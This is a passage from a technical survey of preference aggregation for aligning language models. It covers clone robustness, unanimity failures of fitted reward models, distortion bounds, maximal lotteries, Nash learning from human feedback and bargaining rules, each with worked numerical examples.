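Majority labelling helps in this example because C still wins every head-to-head vote, but it does not always help. Suppose X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, so each has one win. Adding a slightly worse copy of Y gives X and Y two wins each, while Z still has one.

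In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) define a version of clone robustness for reward models. It requires that when an answer close enough to an existing one is added, the two get nearly equal scores and the other answers' scores barely change. They prove that the standard fit isn't robust in this sense, even with a penalty on large scores. They propose giving each answer a weight w, so that a comparison between y and z counts w(y)·w(z) times in the loss.

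The weights come from the answers' positions in a space where similar texts lie close together. A language model can supply these positions by turning each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The weight w(y) is the share of the space that lies closer to y than to any other answer. In one of the paper's examples, three answers sit at three corners of a square and have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a fourth answer is added very close to the third, the two together have a weight of 0.42, only a little more than the third had alone, and the weights of the other two fall slightly to 0.34 and 0.24.

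In the running example, suppose A and C each have a weight of one third, and B and B′ each have one sixth. The weighted fit ranks answers by their weighted average win rate, which is 0.567 for C and 0.550 for B, so C wins again. But adding the copy raised B's rate from 0.467. The guarantee assumes that annotators choose between near-copies almost at random, but here everyone prefers B to B′. If they had chosen at random, B's rate would have stayed at 0.467.

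The result also depends on how the developer measures similarity. If the measure gives all four answers the same weight, B wins by 0.600 to 0.588. A measure may also treat two answers as near-copies when they differ only by a "not" that reverses the meaning. Developers no longer have to find and remove every duplicate, but they must decide which differences between answers matter.

Procaccia and colleagues tested their method on one prompt, "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three kinds of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. After the researchers added near-copies to the data, the standard fit gave its highest average score to descriptions of art rather than romance. The weighted fit's scores barely changed. The researchers designed this case to demonstrate the problem and note that it does not establish how often near-copies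 affect real training data.

### Overruling a unanimous preference

If everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer has the higher Borda score. The fit therefore respects unanimity as long as each answer's score can be set independently. But a real reward model must also score answers no annotator has seen, so it calculates scores from features of the text. Changing one answer's score then changes the scores of others.

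In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied linear rewards, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. They proved that a linear reward fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss, or any of a wide range of other convex losses, can rank two answers the wrong way round even when every annotator agrees which is better.

For example, suppose answers differ in length and clarity. Eighty people in a hundred add a point for each extra paragraph, and the other twenty subtract one. Everyone adds 0.05 points for each mark of clarity. All hundred people compare every pair of these four answers:

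| Answer | Extra paragraphs | Clarity | Value to the 80 | Value to the 20 | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 0 | 4 | −4 | 1.75 |
| Q | 3 | 10 | 3.5 | −2.5 | 1.11 |
| R | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Everyone prefers R to S because R is clearer, but the best-fitting reward ranks S higher. It adds 0.44 for each paragraph and subtracts 0.02 for each point of clarity, even though nobody dislikes clarity.

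The negative weight comes from the comparison of P and Q. Eighty people prefer P, but P is only one paragraph longer than Q, so the weight on length alone would predict 61. Subtracting points for clarity lowers Q's score and raises the prediction to 66. It also wrongly puts R below S, but they differ by a single mark, so the mistake adds very little to the loss.

The mistake can grow when the reward model scores new answers. Suppose a new prompt has two equally long answers, one with ten marks for clarity and one with none. At first, the policy gives them equally often. After training with β at 20, it gives the unclear answer about 60 times as often as the clear one.

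A more flexible reward model does not necessarily solve the problem. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) proved that unanimity can also fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network with one hidden layer and bounded weights. Changing the data worked better. Under suitable assumptions, a linear reward respects unanimity if the differences between compared answers are equally large and spread evenly across all directions. The example above breaks both conditions, since Q and S differ by ten marks for clarity and R and S by only one.

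Ge and colleagues proposed replacing the loss with a rule called leximax Copeland subject to PO (Pareto optimality, another name for unanimity). The rule uses Copeland scores to choose among the rankings that some linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can then find feature weights that produce the chosen ranking. The rule follows the majority on every pair whenever a linear reward can do so. In the example, it therefore ranks the answers P, Q, R, S. Ge and colleagues also proved that a linear rule based only on the majority's choice on each pair must sometimes violate unanimity, so the explicit unanimity condition is necessary.

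This rule takes complete rankings as input, but developers usually have only scattered comparisons. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes an algorithm that learns a linear reward from partial preferences. The algorithm violated unanimity and majority preferences less often than the linear Bradley–Terry model, but it is not guaranteed to respect them.

Micha's (2025) short summary of *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, which has the same title as the original paper, suggested that it may be time to reconsider which algorithms developers use when preferences differ. The theorem alone is a weak argument for this, because it shows only that failures are possible. Large groups of annotators seldom agree unanimously, and developers often train the features along with the weights. Hollender and Kraiczy think the problem matters more when the "voters" are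 a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. An answer could then get a higher reward than one that is both more helpful and less harmful.

### How much welfare the fit can lose

In the running example, the fit chooses C, which has a total value of 235. The best option, B, has 450, about 1.9 times as much. A rule's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take on any profile, given the information the rule has.

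Gölz and colleagues assume that each person assigns every answer a value u between 0 and 1, and chooses answer y over answer z with probability σ(η·(u(y) − u(z))). The larger η is, the more reliably people choose the answer they value more.

The noise is useful because people with weak preferences choose less consistently. If we divide the values in the running example by 10 and set η to 5, the A-supporters, who now value C at 0.1 and B at 0, choose B over C 38 per cent of the time, and the B-supporters do so 98 per cent of the time. Overall, B beats C by 59 to 41, and the fitted reward ranks B first. With η at 20, people rarely choose against their preferences, and C wins again.

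Some loss is unavoidable. When there are many options and each person makes only one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) · (1 + e^−η) / (1 − e^−η)

For example, suppose η is 5, and 20 of 100 people value answer X at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the other 80 value X at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. X has a total value of 20, and each other answer has a total of 8. But about half the population chooses X over any other answer, because the 20 nearly always choose it and the 80 often choose it by mistake. Pairs without X also split evenly, since each person values both answers equally. A rule that uses only the comparisons therefore has almost no way to find X, and with slightly different group sizes it could have none.

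Gölz and colleagues proved that the standard fit, without a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, has a distortion of at most the square of this limit.

| η | Limit for any rule with one comparison per person | Upper bound for the standard fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |

When η is large, the fit's worst case is at least about η, which is twice the limit. Maximal lotteries, covered in the next section, achieve the limit.

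The penalty for moving away from the starting policy can make the standard method much worse. Suppose 97 of 100 people value X at 0.2, Y at 0 and Z at 1, while the other three value Y at 1 and the others at 0. With η at 5, X wins 71 per cent of comparisons with Y. But Y wins 3.6 per cent of comparisons with Z, and X only 3.2 per cent, because the three who value Y almost always choose it. If Z appears in the data 200 times as often as X or Y, the comparisons with Z determine the fit, and Y gets a higher score than X.

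This would not matter if the trained policy could give Z, which has the highest score. But suppose the starting policy gives X and Y equally often and almost never gives Z, and the penalty keeps Z rare. Training then moves the policy from X, whose average value is 0.19, towards Y, whose average value is 0.03. In the worst case, the loss grows exponentially with η. If the developer chooses which pairs to compare instead of drawing the two answers independently, no function of η bounds the loss.

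These failures require a mismatch between the answers in the comparisons and the answers the starting policy gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the worst case is when developers draw the comparisons from the starting policy. Halpern and colleagues cite a 2026 follow-up by Oko and three co-authors whose title describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner". The exponential result is a good reason to check where the comparisons come from, but it does not show that ordinary training loses this much welfare.

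The same bounds apply to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to users' choices between two answers. The top-ranked model may be much less useful on average than one below it. Chatbot Arena also compares new and highly ranked models more often than others, and Gölz and colleagues warn that the ranking can depend heavily on how often each model is compared.

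### What one comparison per person cannot show

A developer may care how evenly an answer's benefits are spread, as well as their total. Halpern and colleagues give an example in which one answer is worth 2 to everyone, while another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The totals are equal, but an egalitarian would choose the first answer, as would anyone who maximises the product of these values (Nash welfare). Half the people prefer the first answer and half prefer the second. The comparisons would still split 50:50 if the two answers swapped places, so no rule could use them to identify the more equal answer.

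Asking each person for two comparisons can reveal differences that one comparison per person would miss. Suppose half the people in one population rank three answers X, Y, Z, and the other half rank them Z, Y, X. In a second population, all six possible rankings are equally common. Every pair splits 50:50 in both populations. But in the first, everyone who prefers X to Y also prefers Y to Z, while in the second only a third of them do. The developer can therefore tell the populations apart and see that Y is nobody's last choice in the first.

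Halpern and colleagues report that two 2026 papers, by Chidambaram and colleagues and by Ge and colleagues, prove more general results for linear preferences. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how common each type of preference is. The developer can then maximise total welfare, an egalitarian measure or any other function of people's values.

Another option is to show people three answers and ask for the best one. Nobody in the first population would choose Y, while a third of the second would. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2026) showed that such choices can identify the distribution of preferences almost completely in a model where each person has hidden values for the answers.

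Response times can add information without extra questions. Echenique and colleagues studied how the time someone takes to choose can reveal the strength of their preference. In the running example, an A-supporter might hesitate between C and B, which she values at 1 and 0, while a B-supporter chooses B immediately. But people also take longer when the answers are long or when they are tired, so a developer would have to separate these effects from those of weak preferences.

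Collecting more comparisons from each person helps little if the developer pools them and fits a single Bradley–Terry reward. The fit uses how often each answer wins and doesn't account for which choices came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues found that the same lower bound on its worst-case distortion holds however many comparisons each person makes. To benefit from the extra comparisons, the developer has to record who made them and use a method that analyses each person's choices together. Some researchers fit several rewards instead of one for this reason.

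## Choosing a lottery instead of a winner

A developer who fits a separate reward for each group still has to decide which reward the policy should follow. One option is to use a lottery. A language model's policy already samples its answers at random, so an aggregation rule can return a probability for each answer instead of a single winner.

A lottery can also avoid an arbitrary choice. If three people rank three options XYZ, YZX and ZXY, nothing in the rankings sets one option apart from the others. A rule that must pick a single winner has to choose arbitrarily, while a lottery can give each option a one-third chance.

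### Random dictatorship

The simplest such rule, random dictatorship, picks one person at random and gives the answer she ranks first. In the running example, A wins 45 per cent of the time, B 35 per cent and C 20 per cent. The average total value is 285.5, compared with 235 if C always wins and 450 if B always wins.

Random dictatorship is strategyproof. A person's ballot matters only if the rule draws it, and then her first choice wins, so she can only lose by putting another answer first. The rule is also proportional, since a group with 35 per cent of the people controls 35 per cent of the probability. The near-copy B′ does not change the probabilities because nobody ranks it first.

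Gibbard's 1977 theorem shows that few other rules are strategyproof. It assumes that people submit rankings without ties and judge a lottery by its expected value to them. A rule is strategyproof if no one can raise that expected value by submitting a false ranking, however strongly they prefer some options to others. Gibbard proved that every such rule is equivalent to a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either depends on only one person's ballot or lets only two options win.

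For example, a rule can draw two answers at random and hold a majority vote between them. Nobody gains by lying in a two-way vote. In the running example, C wins two of the three possible votes and B wins one, so C gets 67 per cent and B 33 per cent. But if B′ is on the list, the rule may draw A and B′, and B′ then wins although everyone prefers B. If a developer insists that an answer never be chosen when everyone prefers some other answer, the only strategyproof rules for three or more options are random dictatorships, in which some people may have a higher chance of being picked than others.

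Random dictatorship ignores second choices, so C has only a 20 per cent chance of winning even though nobody ranks it last. It also gives every extreme view a chance of winning in proportion to its support. If one person in a thousand wants the assistant to give out bomb-building instructions, the assistant will do so about once in every thousand requests for them.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) suggests that language models that haven't been fine-tuned resemble random dictatorships. Such a model continues a text roughly as a writer drawn at random from its training data might. The "voters" are the people who wrote the data, and those who wrote more have more weight.

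### Maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over options that no other distribution beats in expected majority margin. The margin M(x, y) is the number of people who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. A lottery p is maximal if, for every other lottery q,

Σ p(x) · q(y) · M(x, y) ≥ 0

where the sum runs over all pairs of options x and y. This is also the solution of a game. Two players each name an option without seeing the other's choice, and the player whose option wins the head-to-head vote receives the margin from the other. The game is zero-sum, because one player's gain is the other's loss. It is also symmetric, so a player who mixes her choices well can always avoid losing on average. The probabilities she should use are a maximal lottery.

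To see how this works with a majority cycle, suppose 45 people rank three answers X, Y, Z, another 35 rank them Y, Z, X, and the other 20 rank them Z, X, Y. X beats Y by a margin of 30, Y beats Z by 60, and Z beats X by 10. Let x, y and z be the probabilities of the three answers. Every lottery is a mixture of single answers, so it is enough to check that ours does not lose to any one of them:

- Against X: 10z − 30y ≥ 0, so z ≥ 3y.
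- Against Y: 30x − 60z ≥ 0, so x ≥ 2z.
- Against Z: 60y − 10x ≥ 0, so 6y ≥ x.

Together these give x ≥ 2z ≥ 6y ≥ x, so x, 2z and 6y must be equal. The probabilities must add up to 1, so X gets 60 per cent, Y 10 per cent and Z 30 per cent. In any three-way cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Random dictatorship would give X 45 per cent, Y 35 per cent and Z 20 per cent.

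The running example has no cycle. Here are its margins, including those for B′:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against B′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| B | 10 | 0 | −30 | 100 |
| C | 10 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| B′ | 10 | −100 | −30 | 0 |

C's row has no negative numbers, so C never loses. Any lottery that sometimes gives another answer loses to C on average, so the maximal lottery gives C every time. Removing B′ leaves the other margins unchanged, so the lottery still gives C every time. By contrast, adding B′ to the data changed the single fitted reward's top answer from C to B.

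### Which axioms they meet

| Property | Random dictatorship | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Yes | Yes |
| Unanimity | Yes | Yes |
| Condorcet consistency | No | Yes |
| Robust to exact clones | Yes | Yes |
| Robust to near-copies | Yes | No |
| Strategyproof | Yes | No |
| Proportional | Yes | No |

*A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (Brandl and Brandt, 2021) lists further advantages of maximal lotteries: no group gains by staying away from the vote, and removing an option that has no chance of winning does not change the lottery.

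Maximal lotteries also satisfy a version of Arrow's conditions. As Maura-Rivero and colleagues explain, Brandl and Brandt proved in 2020 that only one method of ranking lotteries for a group satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, unanimity and anonymity, and that this method ranks the maximal lottery first. The theorem avoids Arrow's impossibility by restricting how people may compare lotteries, so that how strongly they feel doesn't count. In effect, a person must prefer whichever lottery is more likely to give her the better answer, however much better it is. In the running example, a B-supporter values C at 2 and an even chance of A or B at 5 on average. Under the restriction, she has to be indifferent between them because the lottery gives her something better than C half the time and something worse half the time.

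Halpern and colleagues point out that adding a near-copy of an answer can change a maximal lottery, however close the copy is to the original. Suppose X beats Y by 51 to 49, so the lottery gives X 100 per cent of the probability. Someone then adds X′, a paraphrase of X. Two people who prefer X to Y dislike the new wording and rank X′ below Y, so Y beats X′ by 51 to 49. If X′ also beats X by 52 to 48, the three answers form a cycle, and the maximal lottery gives X and X′ 25 per cent each and Y 50 per cent. Under random dictatorship, Y has 49 per cent both before and after X′ is added.

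Maximal lotteries are not strategyproof either. In the X, Y, Z cycle above, a person who ranks the answers Y, Z, X can gain by falsely putting Z first. This cuts Y's margin over Z from 60 to 58, which lowers the probability of X, her least favourite, from 60 to 59.2 per cent and slightly raises the probabilities of both Y and Z.

Groups can gain more by lying. In the running example, suppose all 35 B-supporters falsely rank A above C. A then beats C by 80 to 20, which creates a cycle, and the lottery becomes 30 per cent A, 60 per cent B and 10 per cent C. B-supporters then average 6.2 instead of 2. However, they have to coordinate. If only six of them lie, the lottery gives A a 71 per cent chance and B-supporters average less than 1.

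### Nash learning from human feedback

A developer can compute a maximal lottery directly for a short list of answers, but not for every text a language model might write. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proposes a training method that does not need such a list. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two answers and estimates the probability that a random person prefers the first. The preference model can represent cycles because it compares answers directly instead of scoring each one. In principle, its estimate for a pair also does not depend on which other answers were in the training data.

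The players in the game are now whole policies. P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a random person prefers an answer from policy π to one from policy π′. The developer looks for the policy whose worst result against any opponent is as good as possible:

π* = arg max over π of [ min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′) ]

When both players use π*, they are at a Nash equilibrium, which gives the method its name.

Training repeats three steps:

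1. Draw one answer from the current policy and one from an opponent.
2. Ask the preference model how likely people are to prefer the policy's answer.
3. Use that probability as the reward for the policy's answer in reinforcement learning.

In the simplest form of self-play, the opponent is the current policy, which can make training cycle without settling. In the X, Y, Z cycle, a policy that mostly answers Y makes X a better reply, then Z, then Y again. Older methods converge only if one averages over all past policies, which would mean storing many copies of a large model. Munos and colleagues' Nash-MD algorithm uses an opponent partway between the current policy and the starting policy. They proved that the latest policy then converges, at least when the policy can set the probability of each answer separately. Another version, Nash-EMA, approximates the average of past policies with a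 running average of their parameters.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that the solution of this game is a maximal lottery if there is no penalty for leaving the starting policy. The main step is short. If people who are indifferent choose at random, P(y ≻ z) and P(z ≻ y) add up to 1. The probability of winning is therefore one half plus half the margin, with the margin written as a fraction of the population. Averaging over answers drawn from two policies gives

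P(π ≻ π′) = ½ + ½ · (expected margin of π over π′)

A policy with the best worst-case chance of winning thus also has the best worst-case margin, which is what defines a maximal lottery.

In practice, developers keep the penalty and apply it to both players. The first player's payoff becomes

P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π, π_ref) + τ · KL(π′, π_ref)

where π_ref is the starting or reference policy, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far a policy has moved from it, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is no longer exactly a maximal lottery. Suppose the starting policy in the running example gives A, B and C equally often and τ is 0.02. The equilibrium then gives C about 92 per cent of the time, A 8 per cent and B 0.1 per cent. A does better than B because it loses to C by less, even though B beats A and has the highest total value. The small shares that the penalty preserves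 do not represent the minorities in proportion to their size.

Munos and colleagues argue that their method suits a divided public better than a single reward does. They describe three kinds of people, each with a firm preference about only one pair of answers. The first kind prefers Y to X, the second X to Z, and the third Z to Y. If their shares are 32, 34 and 34 per cent, a fitted reward ranks X first, and a policy trained only to maximise it always answers X. If the shares change to 34, 33 and 33 per cent, the policy always answers Y. The Nash policy's probabilities for X, Y and Z barely change, from 34, 34 and 32 per cent to 33, 33 and 34. This stability depends on the cycle being clear. When two answers are almost tied and there is no cycle, the Nash policy can switch just as abruptly, because a majority of 51 to 49 is enough to make it always give the majority's answer.

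### Tests with three colours

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model without instruction training, by prompting it for its favourite colour. For each experiment, they generated 2,048 comparisons by repeatedly drawing two colours and a simulated person to choose between them. They trained one copy of the model with a fitted reward and another through self-play, with no penalty in either case for moving away from the starting policy.

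| Simulated people | Reward-based training | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Two rank red, green, blue; three rank blue, red, green | Red almost always | Blue almost always |
| The same five without green | Blue almost always | Blue almost always |
| Three people whose rankings form a cycle | Green almost always | Each colour about a third of the time |

In the first experiment, three people in five rank blue first, but red has the higher Borda score, 7 to 6. Removing green reverses the result for the reward-based policy, even though everyone's preference between red and blue stays the same. In the experiment with cyclic preferences, the colours have equal Borda scores, so green presumably won because of small chance variations in training.

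The experiment confirms the theory in a very simple setting, but it does not compare the two training methods fairly. The self-play policy trained for 30 passes and the reward-based policy for 4, with different batch sizes and learning rates. The researchers also spread a tenth of each self-play batch evenly over the three colours, which helps the policy keep exploring. Self-play used the exact percentages from the data, so it did not have to learn a preference model. The paper reports no repeated runs.

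Evidence from realistic text comes from summarisation. According to Maura-Rivero and colleagues, Munos and colleagues found that preference models agreed with human ratings more often than reward models did, and that Nash-MD produced better summaries than their reward-based baseline. Another language model, PaLM 2, judged the summaries. People also tend to agree about what makes a good summary, so these results support the training method more than its handling of deep disagreement.

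### Finding the lottery with an urn

Brandl and Brandt found a way to reach a maximal lottery without a matrix or a central computer. They start with an urn full of balls, each labelled with an option, and repeat the following round:

1. A random voter draws two balls and says which option she prefers.
2. That option is the decision for this round.
3. She relabels the losing ball with the winning option and puts both balls back.
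4. Occasionally, someone draws a ball and gives it a random label, so that no option disappears for good.

With enough balls in the urn and a low enough rate of random relabelling, the decisions over many rounds come close to a maximal lottery. People vote repeatedly, as in iterated voting, but the long-run result does not depend on the urn's initial contents or the order in which people vote. Voters can also join, leave or change their minds during the process.

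In a simulation with 900 voters, 50 balls and a Condorcet winner that beat each rival by 600 to 300, the winner held at least 90 per cent of the balls in all but three rounds from round 177 on. Only 160 voters had taken part by round 177. For majority cycles, Brandl and Brandt used 5,000 balls in one simulation and 50,000 in another. With too few balls or too little random relabelling, a single option can fill the urn for long stretches.

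A voter who cares only about the current round does best to answer honestly. One who thinks ahead may still gain by lying, because her choice changes the urn for later rounds. That incentive would disappear without relabelling, but a Condorcet winner would no longer be guaranteed to prevail. If the urn always held equal numbers of A, B and C and each voter drew two different options, A and B would each win 30 per cent of the rounds and C 40 per cent, in proportion to their Borda scores.

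Each urn settles only one question, but an assistant keeps getting new ones. *Adaptive Preference Aggregation* (2025) extends the urn process to adapt to the user's context while keeping the good properties of maximal lotteries. Self-play works similarly, with the policy's probabilities in place of the balls. Each comparison makes answers like the winner more likely. Unlike an urn, a policy can also apply what it learns from one prompt to others.

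### The best guarantee that comparisons allow

Gölz and colleagues proved that the distortion of Nash learning never exceeds the limit given earlier for rules that use one comparison per person, so no such rule can have a better worst case. The limit is about 2.5 when η, which measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more, is 5.

The proof replaces the curved Bradley–Terry formula with a straight-line bound. If a person values answer x at u(x) and answer y at u(y), both between 0 and 1, then at η = 5

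P(x preferred to y) − ½ ≤ 1.25 · u(x) − 0.493 · u(y)

The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons against every opponent, including the policy with the highest average value. Averaging the inequality over people and answers therefore gives 0 ≤ 1.25 · W(Nash) − 0.493 · W(best), where W is a policy's average value to the population. The best policy's average value is thus at most 1.25/0.493, or about 2.5, times that of the Nash policy.

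No rule can improve on this because votes on every pair of answers can split evenly and hide the most valuable answer, as in the earlier example of 20 people who love one answer. Asking each person for several comparisons could help, but Gölz and colleagues showed that the limit still applies to any rule that gives an answer no more than an equal share of the probability when it loses every head-to-head vote. To do better, a developer would sometimes have to favour an answer that loses to all the others.

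The bound also holds with the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, as long as we compare the Nash policy only with policies that stay at least as close to the reference. In the earlier example, reward-based training moved the policy from X to the much less valuable Y. Nash learning would compare X and Y directly and favour X.

### Strong preferences, minorities and chance

The maximal lottery in the running example always picks C, although B has nearly twice the total value. This is because majority margins count a B-supporter's strong preference the same as an A-supporter's weak one. Noisy choices can partly correct this, since they carry some information about how strong preferences are. In the earlier noisy version of the example, with η at 5, B beats both A and C, so the maximal lottery picks B. When people choose more reliably, C wins again, so a developer who wants strong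 preferences to count has to collect more than pairwise choices.

A more serious problem is that a maximal lottery can ignore a large minority. If A and B were the only answers, B would win by 55 to 45 and the assistant would never give A. Halpern and colleagues describe a related problem, preference collapse, in which training concentrates a policy on a few favoured answers and further amplifies the majority's views. A maximal lottery does not prevent this when there is a Condorcet winner, so the claim that Nash learning reflects diverse preferences holds mainly when majority preferences form a cycle.

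Random dictatorship protects minorities, but it also gives extreme views their share. Halpern and colleagues also describe a method that fits a small set of rewards whose combined choices match the population's percentages on each pair. The assistant can then draw one of the resulting policies at random. In the running example, three rewards with weights of 45, 35 and 20 per cent would match every percentage, and the assistant would give A, B and C at those rates. However, several sets can fit other data equally well. An equal mix of the rankings XYZ and ZYX gives the same pairwise percentages as an equal mix of all six rankings, but the assistant would never choose Y under the first mix and would choose it a third of the time under the second.

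Maximal lotteries leave nothing to chance when there is a Condorcet winner, and *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) cites strong evidence that most real political elections have one. Some people may still object to leaving any decision to chance. The paper adds that people who dislike risk have less reason to worry when a group makes many decisions, because good and bad draws even out.

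Neither reply fully applies to an assistant. A prompt has far more possible answers than an election has candidates, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues concede that a single text is unlikely to beat all the others. They expect a set of good answers to beat everything outside it, so that the lottery chooses only among good answers. This is reassuring when those answers differ only in wording, but less so when they give opposite advice. The draws also average out over the millions of conversations a developer sees, but not for a user who asks about a medical decision once.

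Training is also harder because the target in self-play moves as the policy changes, whereas a fitted reward stays fixed. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that a simple form of self-play converges with high probability, but its analysis also suggests a possible limit on stability. To address this, the paper proposes Nash Prox, which splits training into stages and discourages the policy from moving far from where the last stage ended. It reports that the method also works for fine-tuning language models. When the choice is among a short list of fixed answers, a developer can skip this training and use linear programming to find the maximal lottery directly from the table of margins.

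## Bargaining and welfare functions over policies

Maximal lotteries and random dictatorship ignore the strength of people's preferences. A developer who knows people's cardinal values can instead choose a standard of fairness and look for the policy that scores best on it. Pooled pairwise comparisons do not reveal those values, so the developer needs more data about each person. Some fairness standards also require comparing values between people, and others require a disagreement point.

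### Four standards

Suppose the assistant draws its answer from a lottery p, and let uᵢ(p) be the expected value of that lottery to person i. If bargaining fails, she gets dᵢ, her value at the disagreement point. Let mᵢ be the most she could get from a lottery that leaves nobody below the disagreement point.

| Rule | Picks the lottery with the highest | Disagreement point | Compares values between people |
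|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Σ wᵢ · uᵢ(p) | None | Yes, through the weights |
| Nash | Π (uᵢ(p) − dᵢ) | Required | No |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | smallest (uᵢ(p) − dᵢ) / (mᵢ − dᵢ) | Required | No |
| Maximin | smallest uᵢ(p) | None | Yes, by level |

The economist John Harsanyi gave the weighted sum its best-known defence in 1955. His theorem assumes that the group, like each person in it, ranks lotteries by expected value, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone in it is. The group's value for a lottery then depends only on its members' values for that lottery. Since the group's and the members' values are all linear in the probabilities, the group's value must be a weighted sum of the members' values, plus a constant. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) relies on the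 theorem in considering only weighted sums. The theorem does not determine the weights, which can decide which answer wins.

John Nash derived his product in 1950 from four axioms for two bargainers, and the result extends to larger groups:

- Pareto optimality: no other outcome is better for someone and worse for nobody.
- Symmetry: if the parties' positions are identical, they gain equally.
- Scale invariance: changing the zero or the unit of one party's values does not change the outcome, as long as her disagreement value changes with them.
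- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing outcomes that the parties would not have chosen makes no difference.

The last axiom shares its name with Arrow's condition, but it is about which outcomes are possible, not how people rank other options.

The proof starts with the outcome that has the highest product of gains and rescales everyone's values so that each of the n parties gains 1. No possible outcome can then have gains that add up to more than n, because moving a little way towards it would raise the product. If every set of gains adding up to n or less were possible, symmetry and Pareto optimality would pick a gain of 1 for everyone. The last axiom implies that removing the outcomes that are not possible does not change this choice.

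Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced that axiom in 1975 with monotonicity, which says that if new outcomes improve what one party could get, and the other party's best possible result stays the same, the first party must not end up with less. Their solution gives each party the same fraction of its best possible gain. With three or more parties, equal fractions can leave some gains unused, so a developer may then need to raise the next-smallest fraction.

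Maximin depends on an equity axiom. If two people disagree about which of two outcomes is better, and one of them is worse off than the other under both, the group adopts the worse-off person's preference. A refinement of maximin breaks ties by comparing outcomes for the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so on.

### The running example

Suppose the assistant declines to answer if bargaining fails, and everyone values that at 0. With each person counted equally, the four rules choose these lotteries:

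| Rule | A | B | C | Value to an A-supporter | Value to a B-supporter | Value to a C-supporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Nash | 45% | 55% | 0% | 1.80 | 5.50 | 2.75 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 45.0% | 45.5% | 9.5% | 1.90 | 4.74 | 2.84 |
| Maximin | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% | 2.47 | 2.47 | 2.47 |

The total value is 450 under the sum, which gives the 45 A-supporters nothing, and falls to 329, 308 and 247 under the others. Maximizing the sum never requires a lottery, because a lottery's total is an average of its answers' totals and cannot exceed the highest of them.

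Under Nash bargaining, if C has zero probability, the product is proportional to a⁴⁵ · b⁵⁵, where a and b are the probabilities of A and B. It is highest when a is 45 per cent and b is 55 per cent, which are the shares of people who prefer each answer. Moving any probability to C would lower it. The B-supporters' 10 has no more effect than the A-supporters' 4, so with two answers and this disagreement point, Nash bargaining gives the same result as random dictatorship. The strength of preferences can matter only when people have more than two options or more than one question to settle.

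Removing C from the list leaves the Nash lottery unchanged, as the independence axiom requires. The Kalai–Smorodinsky lottery changes to 50 per cent each for A and B, because the best possible result for C's supporters falls from 6 to 5.

Multiplying the A-supporters' values by ten switches the sum to A, as tripling them did. The Nash product for every lottery rises by the same factor, 10⁴⁵, so the Nash lottery stays at 45 and 55 per cent. The Kalai–Smorodinsky lottery doesn't change either. Maximin shifts against the A-supporters. They now value C at 10 and seem easy to satisfy, so it gives B 44 per cent, C 56 per cent and A nothing. People can therefore gain by understating their values under maximin and by exaggerating them under the sum.

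The rules also differ in how group size affects their results. Maximin and Kalai–Smorodinsky would choose the same lotteries even if only one A-supporter were left. The Nash bargaining result depends on who counts as a party. If each group had one negotiator with equal standing, A would get 33 per cent and B 67 per cent.

### The disagreement point

Suppose the A-supporters could fall back on another assistant that they value at 1, while the other groups still get 0 if talks fail. The Nash lottery then gives A 59 per cent and B 41 per cent. The A-supporters' preferences are the same as before, but they now have less to lose if talks fail.

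The change is larger if the assistant still answers when talks fail. The A-supporters' expected value times 0.25, plus the B-supporters' times 0.045, plus the C-supporters' times 0.11, equals exactly 1 for every lottery over the three answers, so a lottery that gives one group more must give another less. If the disagreement point is one of these lotteries, then whenever a deal would help one group, another will refuse it. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions therefore both select the disagreement point, whether it is C or a one-third chance of each answer.

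A developer might consider several defaults natural, including refusal, the starting policy, or a separate assistant for each group. Nash's axioms remove the need to compare people's values, but they don't determine which default to use, and the developer's choice of default can matter just as much.

### The moral parliament

A person who is unsure which moral theory is right faces a similar problem. One approach is to maximise expected moral value, weighting each theory by its probability. But this requires a common scale for the theories, just as the sum requires one for people.

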